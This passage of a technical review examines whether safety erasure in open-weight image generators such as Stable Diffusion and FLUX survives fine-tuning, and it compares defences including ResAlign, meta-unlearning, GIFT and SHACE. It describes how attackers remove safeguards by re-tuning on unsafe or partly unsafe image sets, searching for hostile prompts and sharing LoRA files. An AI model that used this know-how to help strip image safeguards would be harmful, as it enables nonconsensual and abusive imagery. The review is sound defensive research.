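Alam and colleagues built the SPQR benchmark around this problem. The letters stand for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety is the share of images from harmful prompts that the judges consider harmless. Prompt adherence and quality come from the CLIP score and FID. Robustness depends on what the researchers call safety drift:

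$$\Delta=h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}},\qquad R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $h$ is the percentage of harmful images before or after benign fine-tuning. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four parts, which a single poor result pulls down sharply:

$$\text{SPQR}=\frac{4}{1/S+1/P+1/Q+1/R}$$

If fine-tuning changes nothing, $\Delta$ is 0 and $R$ is a middling 0.5. A model that was otherwise perfect would then score 4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 2), or 0.8. A score above 0.8 means that the model produced fewer harmful images after fine-tuning than before. A model can therefore score higher by accidentally becoming safer than by staying perfectly stable.

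The next table covers six of the eleven methods, all on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The third column gives the change in harmful images, in percentage points, calculated from $R$ using the formula. The overall scores are for full fine-tuning.

| Method | $R$, full fine-tuning | Implied change | $R$, LoRA | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | −3.9 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.942 | −2.8 | 0.819 | 0.940 |
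| ESD | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.950 | 0.866 |
| MACE | 0.657 | −0.6 | 0.670 | 0.842 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | +0.5 | 0.923 | 0.689 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | +1.7 | 0.087 | 0.411 |

Taken literally, these figures mean that training on everyday photographs made RECE, UCE, ESD and MACE safer, and made AdvUnlearn less safe by under two points. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of ESD and MACE as degrading. Some of the numbers are also impossible if safety and robustness were measured on the same prompts. STEREO's safety score of 0.992 means that 0.8 percent of its images were harmful before fine-tuning, so that rate could not have fallen by the 2.5 points its LoRA result implies.

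The absolute values of $R$ therefore don't reliably measure how much safety a model loses. Alam and colleagues advise readers to rely on the ranking, which hardly changed when they altered the weights and scaling in the formula. RECE lasted best and AdvUnlearn did badly in both this ranking and Li and colleagues' study. SPQR's full fine-tuning changed only the denoising network, which suggests that AdvUnlearn's weakness in Li and colleagues' study wasn't just a result of retraining its encoder.

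### Which kinds of training do the most damage

Six of the eleven methods were more robust after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, four were less robust, including AdvUnlearn and UCE, and RECE scored the same. Alam and colleagues conclude that LoRA is generally safer, but these results support that for only some methods. They argue that a small add-on has less room to disturb the safeguard. In a further test on three versions of Stable Diffusion, larger add-ons did lower robustness for every method they tried, but a user still can't assume that a LoRA add-on is harmless because it is small.

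Robustness fell further when the captions weren't in English. When the researchers fine-tuned on everyday photographs with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, ESD's average robustness was 0.291, compared with 0.684 for English captions. RECE's fell from 0.980 to 0.740. Translated captions don't resemble prohibited content, so a company can't avoid the problem just by checking its training pictures for nudity.

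Fine-tuning on artistic and medical images tended to reduce the safety gains less than fine-tuning on the multilingual data. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because a model fine-tuned on X-rays and brain scans may drift towards generating scans and so produce fewer harmful images of any kind.

Quality checks do not reveal the loss of safety. FID improved after fine-tuning for all eleven methods, and images followed their prompts at least as well as before. AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not had the lowest robustness, yet their FID improved by 57 and 64 points. A company that fine-tunes a model on its product photographs would see better pictures and would find the loss only by repeating the safety tests.

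### Tests on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

Alam and colleagues repeated their test on two transformer-based models, using only ESD and UCE.

| Model | ESD, English captions | ESD, other languages | UCE, English captions | UCE, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.942 | 0.571 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.559 | 0.300 | 0.850 | 0.620 |
| FLUX | 0.682 | 0.315 | 0.910 | 0.630 |

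The pattern is almost the same on all three models, despite their different designs. UCE lasts better than ESD, and captions in other languages do more harm. This consistency is the best reason to think that results on old models are informative about new ones. But the problems with $R$ also affect the table, so it is better evidence for how the methods rank than for the size of any loss.

UCE's lead on FLUX also calls for some caution, because fine-tuning may again have had little to undo. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, UCE removed little of the nudity from FLUX.1 [dev].

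In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UCE to remove unsafe content from FLUX.1 [schnell] and then fine-tuned the model. On 50 I2P prompts, human raters judged 11 images from the original model unsafe, 3 from the edited model, and 7 from the edited model after fine-tuning. The unedited model produced 9 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone did not raise the count.

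By that count, half of the reduction disappeared, but the sample is too small to establish this. Three unsafe images out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 17 percent, and seven with about 6 to 27 percent. The paper also reports that 12 of the edited model's safe images changed category after fine-tuning, which is impossible given its totals.

The same test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is ambiguous for a different reason. UCE cut the number of unsafe images from 10 to 2. The count then rose to 8 after full fine-tuning, 11 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA, a variant of LoRA. But Stable Diffusion's safety filter had replaced some images with black ones, and it replaced fewer after fine-tuning. If the black images count as unsafe, the edited model had 9, and the fine-tuned versions had 8, 15 and 5. By that count, only the LoRA version looks less safe than the edited model.

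He and colleagues attribute the drop in black images to the filter missing pictures it should have caught. This is possible because they had trained the models to draw in the style of a Japanese cartoon. If they are right, fine-tuning can weaken both the safeguard in the model's weights and the separate filter at once.

### Why harmless pictures can undo a safeguard

One explanation is that drawing harmless things and drawing suppressed things depend on many of the same weights. Let $L_c$ be the ordinary training loss on pictures of the suppressed concept, so that a lower value means the model draws it better. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_f$ the gradient of the loss on the user's pictures. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how the loss responds to a change in each. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the user's pictures changes $L_c$ by approximately

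$$L_c(\theta-\eta g_f)-L_c(\theta)\approx-\eta\,(g_f\cdot g_c)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_f=(3,1)$, $g_c=(1,-1)$ and $\eta=0.1$. The dot product is 3 − 1 = 2, so the loss on the suppressed concept falls by 0.2, and the model gets slightly better at drawing something that never appeared in the training pictures. If the two gradients were at right angles, the product would be zero and the step would have almost no effect on the concept. If the product were negative, fine-tuning would strengthen the safeguard.

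Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to prove that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two kinds of training overlap. They studied a much simpler model, in which the network is a single matrix $W$, and showed that the part of the fine-tuning gradient lying in the erased directions $C$ is at least

$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the input and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the fine-tuning gradients and $C$. With a noise share of 0.25 and an overlap of 0.04, the minimum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.2.

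The result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers define $\gamma$ by the least-overlapping direction. If any fine-tuning direction is at right angles to the erased ones, $\gamma$ is zero and the guarantee disappears, even if other directions overlap a lot. The proof makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it must operate, and the researchers say they don't know whether it extends to real, nonlinear networks.

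Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased golf balls with ESD-u, the version of ESD that changes the layers outside cross-attention, but the model generated golf balls again after training on just 50 pictures of other things. They then trained the erased model further, avoiding the directions it uses for similar concepts. Golf balls took four times as many pictures to return when the similar concepts were things that look like a golf ball, such as pearls and eggs, but only twice as many when they were other sports balls.

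That difference is good evidence that shared visual features matter, because a tennis ball is closer to a golf ball in meaning and an egg is closer in appearance. But the test is indirect, because the researchers restricted their own extra training, not the later fine-tuning, and the extra training included more erasure. The method also made no difference to golf balls erased with ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention. The experiments covered one object and one painter's style, with no unsafe content.

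He et al. suggest a similar cause at the level of single neurons, each of which may respond to several unrelated things. As their edited model learned the cartoon style, it began to draw a previously clothed person partly undressed. The two changes happened together, which fits the explanation, but the paper shows this for only one prompt.

The other main explanation concerns how sensitive the safeguard is to any change in the weights. Safety training lowers a suppression loss, and two models can reach the same low value in very different surroundings. One may sit in a wide, flat valley, where nearby weights are also safe. The other may sit in a narrow one, where a small step in almost any direction leads back to unsafe output. Li and colleagues show that if fine-tuning shifts the $d$ weights by a small random amount of size $\sigma$, the suppression loss rises on average by about

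$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\operatorname{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and $\operatorname{Tr}(H)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the total curvature. With one weight and a shift of 0.1, a curvature of 1 raises the loss by 0.005 and a curvature of 100 raises it by 0.5.

This would explain why a low violative rate is such weak evidence that the gains will last, since testing the finished model measures the valley's depth but not its width. The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. ResAlign, which in theory favours flatter valleys, holds up better under fine-tuning, but it also simulates fine-tuning during safety training, so its success doesn't show that flatness is the reason. Li and colleagues call their analysis qualitative, and it treats fine-tuning as a random change to the weights, whereas real training moves them in particular directions.

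Both explanations could be right. Curvature would determine how easily the safeguard breaks, and overlap would determine whether a given set of pictures pushes the weights in a dangerous direction. Suriyakumar and colleagues also discuss curvature, but of the fine-tuning loss. Where that loss is flat, the user's pictures barely constrain the weights, so even a weak gradient can move them far. A safeguard would be most fragile where the fine-tuning loss is flat and the suppression loss is steep.

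In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li and colleagues found that some attention components drift back towards their original behaviour after fine-tuning.

None of this fully explains why UCE and RECE last. Suriyakumar and colleagues think it helps that UCE's edit is direct and confined to cross-attention. When they fine-tuned only those layers, the erased celebrities still didn't return, so the edit doesn't survive merely because later training misses it. Alam and colleagues give nearly the opposite reason, that these methods spread the safeguard across many layers. An edit that survives fine-tuning can still fail against optimised inputs, which often brought back concepts erased with UCE in Lu and colleagues' tests.

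### From old models to current ones

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion versions from 2022, because the safety methods and their finished models are publicly available for them. The basic mechanism doesn't depend on that older design, since FLUX also uses shared weights for harmless and prohibited content, and users fine-tune it with a similar training loss. Given this and the SPQR results, fine-tuning is likely to undo some of the safety gains on current models too.

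On the same model and the same pictures, the share of the reduction that survived fine-tuning ranged from 11 percent for SafeGen to 77 percent for RECE. Black Forest Labs has not published how it trained FLUX.2 to be safe, so there is no way to tell how much of the reduction in its models would survive. The company's data filtering could help, but in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning also removed much of the benefit of filtering.

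None of these studies fine-tuned a model and then tested whether it would undress a person in an uploaded photograph. All of them used text prompts, and most of the unsafe-content tests covered adult nudity or violence in general. It is therefore unknown whether any safeguard against NCII produced by editing survives fine-tuning.

A business that fine-tunes a model can check it afterwards and try to repair it. Alam and colleagues reapplied the original safety method to three fine-tuned models, which recovered 86 percent of the earlier safety level with RECE, 81 percent with ESD and 60 percent with Forget-Me-Not. FLUX.2 users can't reapply Black Forest Labs' own method unless the company releases it. They would have to add a published method, and none of these studies tested how well that works on a model that has already had the company's training.

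## Do the gains survive deliberate re-tuning, and can a model be trained to resist it?

Someone who retrains a model to restore suppressed imagery can usually recover much of it. In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a very short round of training on unsafe images raised an erased model's nudity rate from 1 percent to 33 percent, and longer training raised it above 50 percent. Several teams have tried to build resistance into the weights. The best of their defences still work well after fine-tuning on harmless data. They also slow recovery when the model is trained on unsafe images, but the teams' published rates don't show that any defence prevents it.

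### What the attacker needs

Adversarial re-tuning is further training meant to restore suppressed output. The attacker in these studies has the weights, some unsafe images and a single graphics card. The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer did the safety training, because the ordinary training formula works the same way on any picture. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

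In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in six ways, then fine-tuned each version on varied unsafe images or on harmless ones. On their test prompts, the unmodified model produced nudity 97 percent of the time. The table gives the nudity rates before fine-tuning and after the longest run of each kind. The "protected" versions had also gone through meta-unlearning, the team's own defence, explained below.

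| Erasure method | Before | After unsafe images | After harmless images | Protected, before | Protected, after unsafe images | Protected, after harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, strength 1 | 6.3% | 34.5% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 4.2% |
| ESD-u, strength 3 | 3.5% | 33.8% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| ESD on all layers, strength 3 | 6.3% | 55.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
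| SDD | 1.4% | 54.2% | 18.3% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 7.7% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 36.6% | 26.8% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 4.2% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 22.5% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 13.4% | 5.6% |

Fine-tuning on unsafe images damaged every version more than fine-tuning on harmless ones. SDD started with the lowest rate of the unprotected models and ended with one of the highest. RECE, which also lasted well under harmless fine-tuning, lost the least.

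No version got back to 97 percent, but the erasure may not account for all of the remaining gap. Gao and colleagues give no rate for the unmodified model after the same training, and it might have fallen too, because fine-tuning on a small set of images can change how a model responds to all sorts of prompts.

An attacker can undo safety training by fine-tuning a model on a collection in which only some of the images are unsafe. In the ResAlign paper, Li and colleagues mixed sexual images into harmless collections in different proportions and used them to fine-tune several safety-trained models. Once 20 percent of the images were unsafe, models trained with most of the existing methods had nudity rates close to the unmodified model's 36 percent on the study's prompts. A business could cause the same loss by accident if it trained on scraped images that nobody had checked.

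Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, saw the same weakness when they retrained an ESD model on Van Gogh's style. The style returned so early that they considered the erased model essentially equivalent to the standard one for an attacker.

### Rehearsing the fine-tuning in advance

ResAlign starts from the idea that ordinary safety training considers only the weights as they are on the day of release. Li and colleagues also estimate what a user's fine-tuning would do to those weights and penalise the harm that would come back:

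$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\bigl[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ for the same weights after simulated fine-tuning. The harm loss $L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model is bad at drawing unsafe pictures, $R$ is a preservation loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two losses.

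Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9 and two models do equally well on preservation. On an invented scale, the first has a harm loss of 1.0 at release and 3.0 after fine-tuning, so its total is 1.0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8. The second has a harm loss of 1.5 at release and 1.7 after fine-tuning, so its total is 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.68. The second model is better under ResAlign's objective, although it is less safe at release.

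The hard part is working out how a small change to the released weights would alter the weights after fine-tuning. An exact answer means tracing the effect back through every step of the simulated training, and a professional graphics card had enough memory for only three steps. Li and colleagues therefore replace the whole process with a simpler problem:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

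The first term is the user's training loss. The second, called a proximal term, penalises distance from the released weights, and $\gamma$ controls how far the fine-tuned weights can move from them. The approximation is reasonable for ordinary users, since fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained image model's weights only slightly.

It also leads to a formula that doesn't require the intermediate steps. For a model with a single weight, the gradient the developer needs is

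$$x=\frac{g}{1+\gamma h}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the harm loss at the fine-tuned weight and $h$ is the curvature of the user's loss there. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $h$ is 0, then $x$ equals $g$. The user's pictures don't constrain this weight at all, so the value the developer chose survives. If $h$ is 3, $x$ is only a quarter of $g$, because the user's training will pull the weight to much the same place wherever it starts. The calculation thus directs the developer's effort towards weights that users' training tends to leave alone. In a real model $h$ is an enormous matrix, and Li and colleagues solve the corresponding equation approximately, in a few rounds.

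The method repeats this process for many simulated users, with different pictures and training methods, and averages the results. Most of the improvement came from this variety. With only the ordinary suppression and preservation losses, the nudity rate after harmless fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7 percent. Penalising regained harm for one fixed kind of user lowered it to 18.3 percent. Varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2 percent, and varying the training methods as well lowered it to 1.9 percent.

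The next table shows the finished method's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It includes $Q$, the number of images needed for a 95 percent chance that at least one shows nudity, calculated from the published rates.

| Fine-tuning of the ResAlign model | Nudity rate | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | About 2,100 |
| DreamBench++ (harmless) | 1.9% | 160 |
| DiffusionDB (harmless) | 6.9% | 43 |
| Unsafe images only | About 24% | 11 |
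| *Unmodified model, for comparison* | *36.0%* | *7* |

ResAlign had the best results in Li and colleagues' comparison when models were fine-tuned on harmless data. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, it kept 81 percent of its reduction, while AdvUnlearn kept 18 percent. But RECE, the most durable older method, kept 77 percent, so ResAlign's lead over it comes mainly from starting at a lower rate. ResAlign did less well on a second set of prompts scored by another classifier, where its reduction fell from 98 to 70 percent after the same fine-tuning.

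Re-tuning on unsafe images undid most of the protection. The 24 percent figure comes from a test in which the attacker also pushed the weights away from their starting point, in case ResAlign protected only the area nearby, but Li and colleagues found that this made little difference compared with ordinary training. The model reached this rate even though its training had prepared it for something similar by including some simulated users with unsafe pictures. An attacker would need 11 images instead of 7, which is hardly an obstacle.

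Attackers may not need to re-tune the model. When Li and colleagues used full access to the weights to search for hostile prompts, they succeeded 34 percent of the time against ResAlign, 83 percent against ESD and 25 percent against AdvUnlearn. Combining ResAlign with AdvUnlearn cut the success rate to 8 percent. Because the two defences address different attacks, a developer would probably want both.

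ResAlign can also distort images. Its default suppression loss is gradient ascent, which doesn't train the model toward any replacement image. The outputs can be wavy or covered in scale-like patterns, sometimes only on the body, and harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones may trigger the same distortion. Replacing gradient ascent with the ESD loss makes the images more coherent but the model less safe, with a nudity rate of 6.1 percent on release and 11.8 percent after harmless LoRA training on DiffusionDB.

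### Making relearning destructive

Meta-unlearning also rehearses fine-tuning, but it tries to make the attacker's success self-defeating. A model that no longer draws nudity still knows related harmless things, such as skin, and Gao and colleagues think that this knowledge makes relearning easier. They train the model so that learning from unsafe images damages the related knowledge. If the rehearsal takes a training step of size $\tau$, the method approximately minimises

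$$-L_F+\tau\lVert g_F\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,(g_F\cdot g_R)$$

where $L_F$ is the ordinary training loss on unsafe pictures, $g_F$ is its gradient, $g_R$ is the gradient of the loss on harmless pictures, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the last term. Minimising $-L_F$ makes the model bad at unsafe pictures from the start. Shrinking $g_F$ means that each hostile training step teaches the model less. The last term turns the two gradients in opposing directions. For example, if $g_F=(2,0)$ and $g_R=(-1,1)$, their dot product is −2, and a hostile step of size 0.1 raises the loss on harmless pictures by 0.2. The attacker gains some nudity and loses some ability to draw people.

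In Gao and colleagues' table, the protected model did better than the plain one for all six erasure methods. The percentages are consistent with 142 test images per model, so a single difference of eight points could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all six differences favouring the protected model. The defence mostly delayed the effect of re-tuning. The plain version of ESD on all layers reached 32 percent after the shortest hostile re-tuning run, and the protected version passed that level after two to four times as much training.

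The damage to the attacker's model was also partly temporary. At the start of hostile training, a protected model prompted with "woman" produced an image with no human features. As training continued, it generated women again, though the quality stayed fairly low. The low quality might frustrate someone who wants photorealistic images, but a nudity rate doesn't measure it.

Training on harmless images did not trigger the damage. The defence changed FID by less than three points in either direction, so ordinary users would lose little image quality. Li and colleagues got weaker results when they tested meta-unlearning. After harmless fine-tuning, its nudity rate was 11.3 percent on DreamBench++ and 15.2 percent on DiffusionDB, compared with 1.9 and 6.9 percent for ResAlign. They suspect that simulating one fixed kind of fine-tuning during training protects a model poorly against other kinds.

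### Scrambling or separating the unsafe concept

GIFT takes aim at what the model retains internally. A model can draw a concept badly while its inner layers still represent the concept clearly, in which case later training only has to reconnect those layers to the output. Abdalla and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of training step. In one, the whole denoising network trains normally on harmless pictures. In the other, only the cross-attention layers change, to minimise this loss on unsafe pictures:

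$$-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2+\beta\sum_j\lVert z_j-n_j\rVert^2$$

The first part is gradient ascent again. In the second, $z_j$ is what layer $j$ computes from an unsafe picture and $n_j$ is random noise with the same average and spread, so training pushes the layer's response towards noise. The reasoning is that an output can't carry more information about a picture than the layers that feed it, so if the inner layers hold nothing useful about the unsafe picture, the attacker should have nothing to reconnect.

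Tests of GIFT covered 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornographic images. It blocked Van Gogh's style completely for the first part of the attack. Later the model began to produce near-copies of its training pictures, but it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. With pornographic images, the model mostly produced noise or failed pictures. The same attacks worked quickly on ESD.

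Abdalla and colleagues also compared GIFT with IMMA, an earlier defence that searches for weights that make hostile fine-tuning less effective. IMMA blocked relearning at least as well as GIFT, but it also damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects. GIFT was somewhat less resistant, but people could still personalise the model.

The evidence for GIFT consists mainly of similarity scores and sample pictures. Without violative rates, its resistance to unsafe images can't be compared with ResAlign's. Abdalla and colleagues also protected each model against only one concept at a time, and they acknowledge that the protection may worsen pictures of harmless subjects that look similar. Further training on a harmless landscape prompt improved the protected model's pictures and strengthened its resistance to pornographic images, whereas harmless training weakened nearly every safeguard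 in the studies described earlier. They leave the reason for this difference to future work.

In *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, Pan, Gao and colleagues present LCFDSD, which trains the model to place clean and harmful images further apart in its latent space instead of using noise. This should make harmful images harder to relearn because of catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose old abilities when it learns something very different. They report that the method effectively prevented harmful output after malicious fine-tuning.

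Li and colleagues' tests of LCFDSD were much less favourable. When they applied it to an ESD model, the better of its two variants had nudity rates of 22.4 and 24.7 percent after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 16.6 and 22.1 percent for ESD alone. FID rose from about 17 to 47, a severe loss of image quality. Pan and colleagues designed the method for hostile training, so tests with harmless data may understate its benefits. Even so, a developer would be accepting much worse images from a model that ordinary users could make unsafe more easily than one with ESD alone.

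### Storing the erasure where later training won't reach it

Three other defences try to choose more carefully which part of the model the erasure changes, or where the training comes to rest. Projected gradient unlearning, from Aladawi and colleagues, is a hardening step for a model that has already been through erasure. It begins by running the model on harmless concepts that resemble the erased one and recording the main directions in each layer's inputs. A matrix $P$ represents those directions. Further training then replaces each gradient $g$ with

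$$g_\perp=g-gP$$

If $g=(3,4)$ and the recorded direction is the first axis, then $gP=(3,0)$ and the update uses only $(0,4)$.

Aladawi and colleagues write that this guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. That claim is unsupported, because the formula does not restrict the user's later training and the erased golf balls returned. The erasure of Van Gogh's style held up better, with a classifier's peak recognition rate falling from 71 to 29 percent. But the researchers counted a style as having returned at 30 percent, so the result they call "no revival" was only one percentage point below their threshold.

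In their comparison, meta-unlearning kept golf balls below the cut-off throughout but let Van Gogh's style return. The researchers suggest that a style is spread across many layers while an object is more concentrated, so the two need different defences. That is plausible, but testing one style and one object isn't enough to establish it.

In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), Li and colleagues introduced SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure). Attention layers contain several "heads" that work side by side, each with its own block of weights. The team fine-tuned the original model in several ways on unrelated subjects and identified the heads whose output changed least. These stable heads tend to return towards their original behaviour after a user fine-tunes the model, so an erasure stored in them may not last. SHACE freezes 30 of these heads during erasure and changes the remaining weights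 instead.

In one experiment, the researchers erased guns from each model and then personalised it with a few pictures of a dog. The table shows how often guns still appeared. Custom Diffusion, another personalisation method, updates only a small part of the model.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
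| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

All these percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 images per test. After DreamBooth, that would mean 12 images with guns for ESD, four for ResAlign and three for SHACE. SHACE's advantage over ESD is convincing, but its advantage over ResAlign on this measure could easily be luck. The gap between SHACE and ResAlign was wider in a test that searched for hostile prompts, which succeeded after DreamBooth 16 percent of the time against SHACE and 56 percent against ResAlign.

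The team's own control experiments raise doubts about the explanation. With no heads frozen, the rate of generated guns rose from 0 to 34 percent after DreamBooth, so freezing clearly helped. But freezing 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable ones, held the rate to 4 percent, slightly better than SHACE. Choosing stable heads helped against hostile prompts, which succeeded 42 percent of the time with random heads frozen and 38 percent with the least stable ones, but most of that difference existed before fine-tuning. Persistence may depend more on leaving part of the network untouched than on which part is chosen.

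Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, think that most erasure is fragile because the training never reaches a stable point. Gradient ascent has no stopping point, since the error on unwanted images can always grow. Training a model to treat an unwanted image as if it had a harmless caption doesn't reach a stable point either, because at low noise the image still visibly contains the unwanted content. Meanwhile, the preservation loss keeps the weights close to the original model, so further training can undo the erasure.

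Yuan and colleagues' method, DiMUM, pairs each unwanted prompt with alternative images and trains the model to memorise them, using a loss that converges. The weights should then settle at a new minimum of that loss and be less likely to return to their earlier state. Yuan and colleagues report that DiMUM resisted their own relearning attack better than earlier methods did.

That attack has a hostile purpose, but its training images exclude whatever the developer erased, so it is a good test of whether old knowledge resurfaces. An attacker with unsafe images could retrain a DiMUM model the same way DiMUM retrained the original, by pairing the same prompts with different pictures and training until the model learns them. This is possible because reaching a minimum of the training loss for one set of pictures doesn't prevent the model from being trained on another.

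### What each defence has faced

The defences have been tested against different attacks and take developers different amounts of time to apply. Li and colleagues timed ResAlign, LCFDSD and meta-unlearning on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found that meta-unlearning took about twelve hours. Aladawi and colleagues report about two hours for meta-unlearning, presumably because they ran it differently.

| Defence | Re-tuning with unsafe images | Harmless fine-tuning | Models | Cost to the developer |
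|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign | Yes, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and XL, and two community models | About an hour, distorted pictures |
| Meta-unlearning | Yes | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.4, with sample images from XL | 2 to 12 hours |
| LCFDSD | Yes | Yes, by Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 in Li and colleagues' tests | About 40 minutes, much worse image quality |
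| GIFT | Yes | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Separate training for each concept |
| Projected gradient unlearning | No | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | About 6 minutes |
| DiMUM | No, the attack excludes erased content | Yes, as an attack | Conditional diffusion models | Replacement images for whatever is erased |
| SHACE | No | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 | Trial fine-tuning runs to find stable heads |

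The newest model named here is Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, which still uses a convolutional denoising network. On that model, ResAlign's nudity rate rose only from 3.3 to 5.9 percent after harmless LoRA training on DiffusionDB, so the method carries over to a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This result doesn't show whether it would carry over to a transformer such as FLUX.2. It would certainly need more computing resources there, because ResAlign already needed a peak of 56 gigabytes of memory on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose denoising network is less than a thirtieth the size of the one in FLUX.2 [dev].

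### Is full resistance possible?

The ResAlign researchers consider perfect resistance to re-tuning on unsafe images extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. On this view, even if erasure removed every trace of a concept, an attacker could teach it to the model as a new subject, and pretrained image models are very good at learning new subjects from a few pictures. An experiment by Creţu and colleagues supports this, because their model learned to draw Sprigatito, a character that was not in its original training data.

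The argument assumes that the model can still learn. A developer could avoid the problem by releasing weights that nobody can usefully fine-tune, but fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people want open weights. A complete defence would have to let users teach a model new faces, clothes and poses while preventing them from teaching it nudity, even though the training formula is the same for both.

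Meta-unlearning and GIFT attempt that separation by making the model respond badly to training on unsafe pictures in particular. But they shape the model only around the weights the developer releases. ResAlign has the same limit, since its proximal approximation assumes that fine-tuning stays close to those weights. Someone who trains for long enough can move the model outside that region, where these methods aren't guaranteed to work. A better method may still be possible, but the SHACE team also describes the lack of any guarantee against explicit relearning as a common limitation of erasure methods that change the weights.

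Casper and colleagues set a more modest goal, which is to make safeguards difficult to remove. The ResAlign team, despite its own pessimism, argues similarly that most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm, so a defence that survives their training is still valuable, and that a defence that makes attackers work harder may deter some of them.

That is a fair reply for people who act alone and give up easily, but it is weaker against a few skilled and determined people, because one of them can do the work and share the result as a LoRA file. Attackers can also switch to a different open model. Once re-tuning a well-protected model is harder than using a less protected one, further protection may move abuse to other models without reducing it much, though it would still deny attackers the better model's image quality.

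The kind of effort a defence requires from an attacker matters as well as the amount. Having to collect many more unsafe images would be a small inconvenience to someone re-tuning a model to produce adult nudity, because those images are easy to find. It would be a bigger obstacle to someone trying to produce CSAM, because possessing the material is a crime and gathering more of it adds to the risk of being caught. However, some of the most dangerous offenders may already have it.

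Research on language models gives some idea of how much re-tuning a safeguard might withstand. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole scientific or engineering fields from the training data can build fairly durable safeguards, while removing simpler things such as toxic language does not. Nudity is probably one of the simpler things, because a model that already draws people has relatively little left to learn, whereas a scientific field takes a great deal of material. If so, image developers shouldn't expect their safeguards against nudity to last as well as filtering has for hazardous biology.

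### A test that would settle it for a release

Black Forest Labs' evaluation did not establish how hard the safeguards in FLUX.2 are to remove. Casper and colleagues consider tests of deliberately modified models necessary for judging the real-world risks of open weights. For FLUX.2, testers could fine-tune the released model on more and more unsafe images, with increasing amounts of compute, and plot the violative rate at each level. They would do the same with a control that had no mitigations, ideally the checkpoint from just before safety training.

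The table shows invented results for two safeguards with the same 98 percent reduction on release.

| Attacker's effort | Unmitigated control | Fragile safeguard | Durable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Small | 35% | 31% | 2% |
| Medium | 50% | 49% | 15% |
| Large | 60% | 60% | 56% |

The fragile safeguard is almost gone after a small effort. The durable one eventually fails too, but the attacker needs much more effort to reach the same rate. The control column is needed because training on unsafe images raises the control's rate as well. Without it, a reader could take the fragile model's 31 percent to mean that the safeguard had only weakened, when almost none of it was left.

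A second control, a small model trained without any of the unwanted content, would show how much protection comes from never having learned it. A safeguard that provided nearly as much protection would be about as good as erasure can get.

The testers should use several training methods and report the most successful one. They should include some that the developer did not prepare the model for, because it may resist those less well. In ResAlign's experiments, a version prepared only for full fine-tuning had a nudity rate of 2.8 percent after full fine-tuning and 8.4 percent after LoRA. The testers should also judge whether the images are good enough to be useful to an attacker, since a defence like meta-unlearning works partly by spoiling them.

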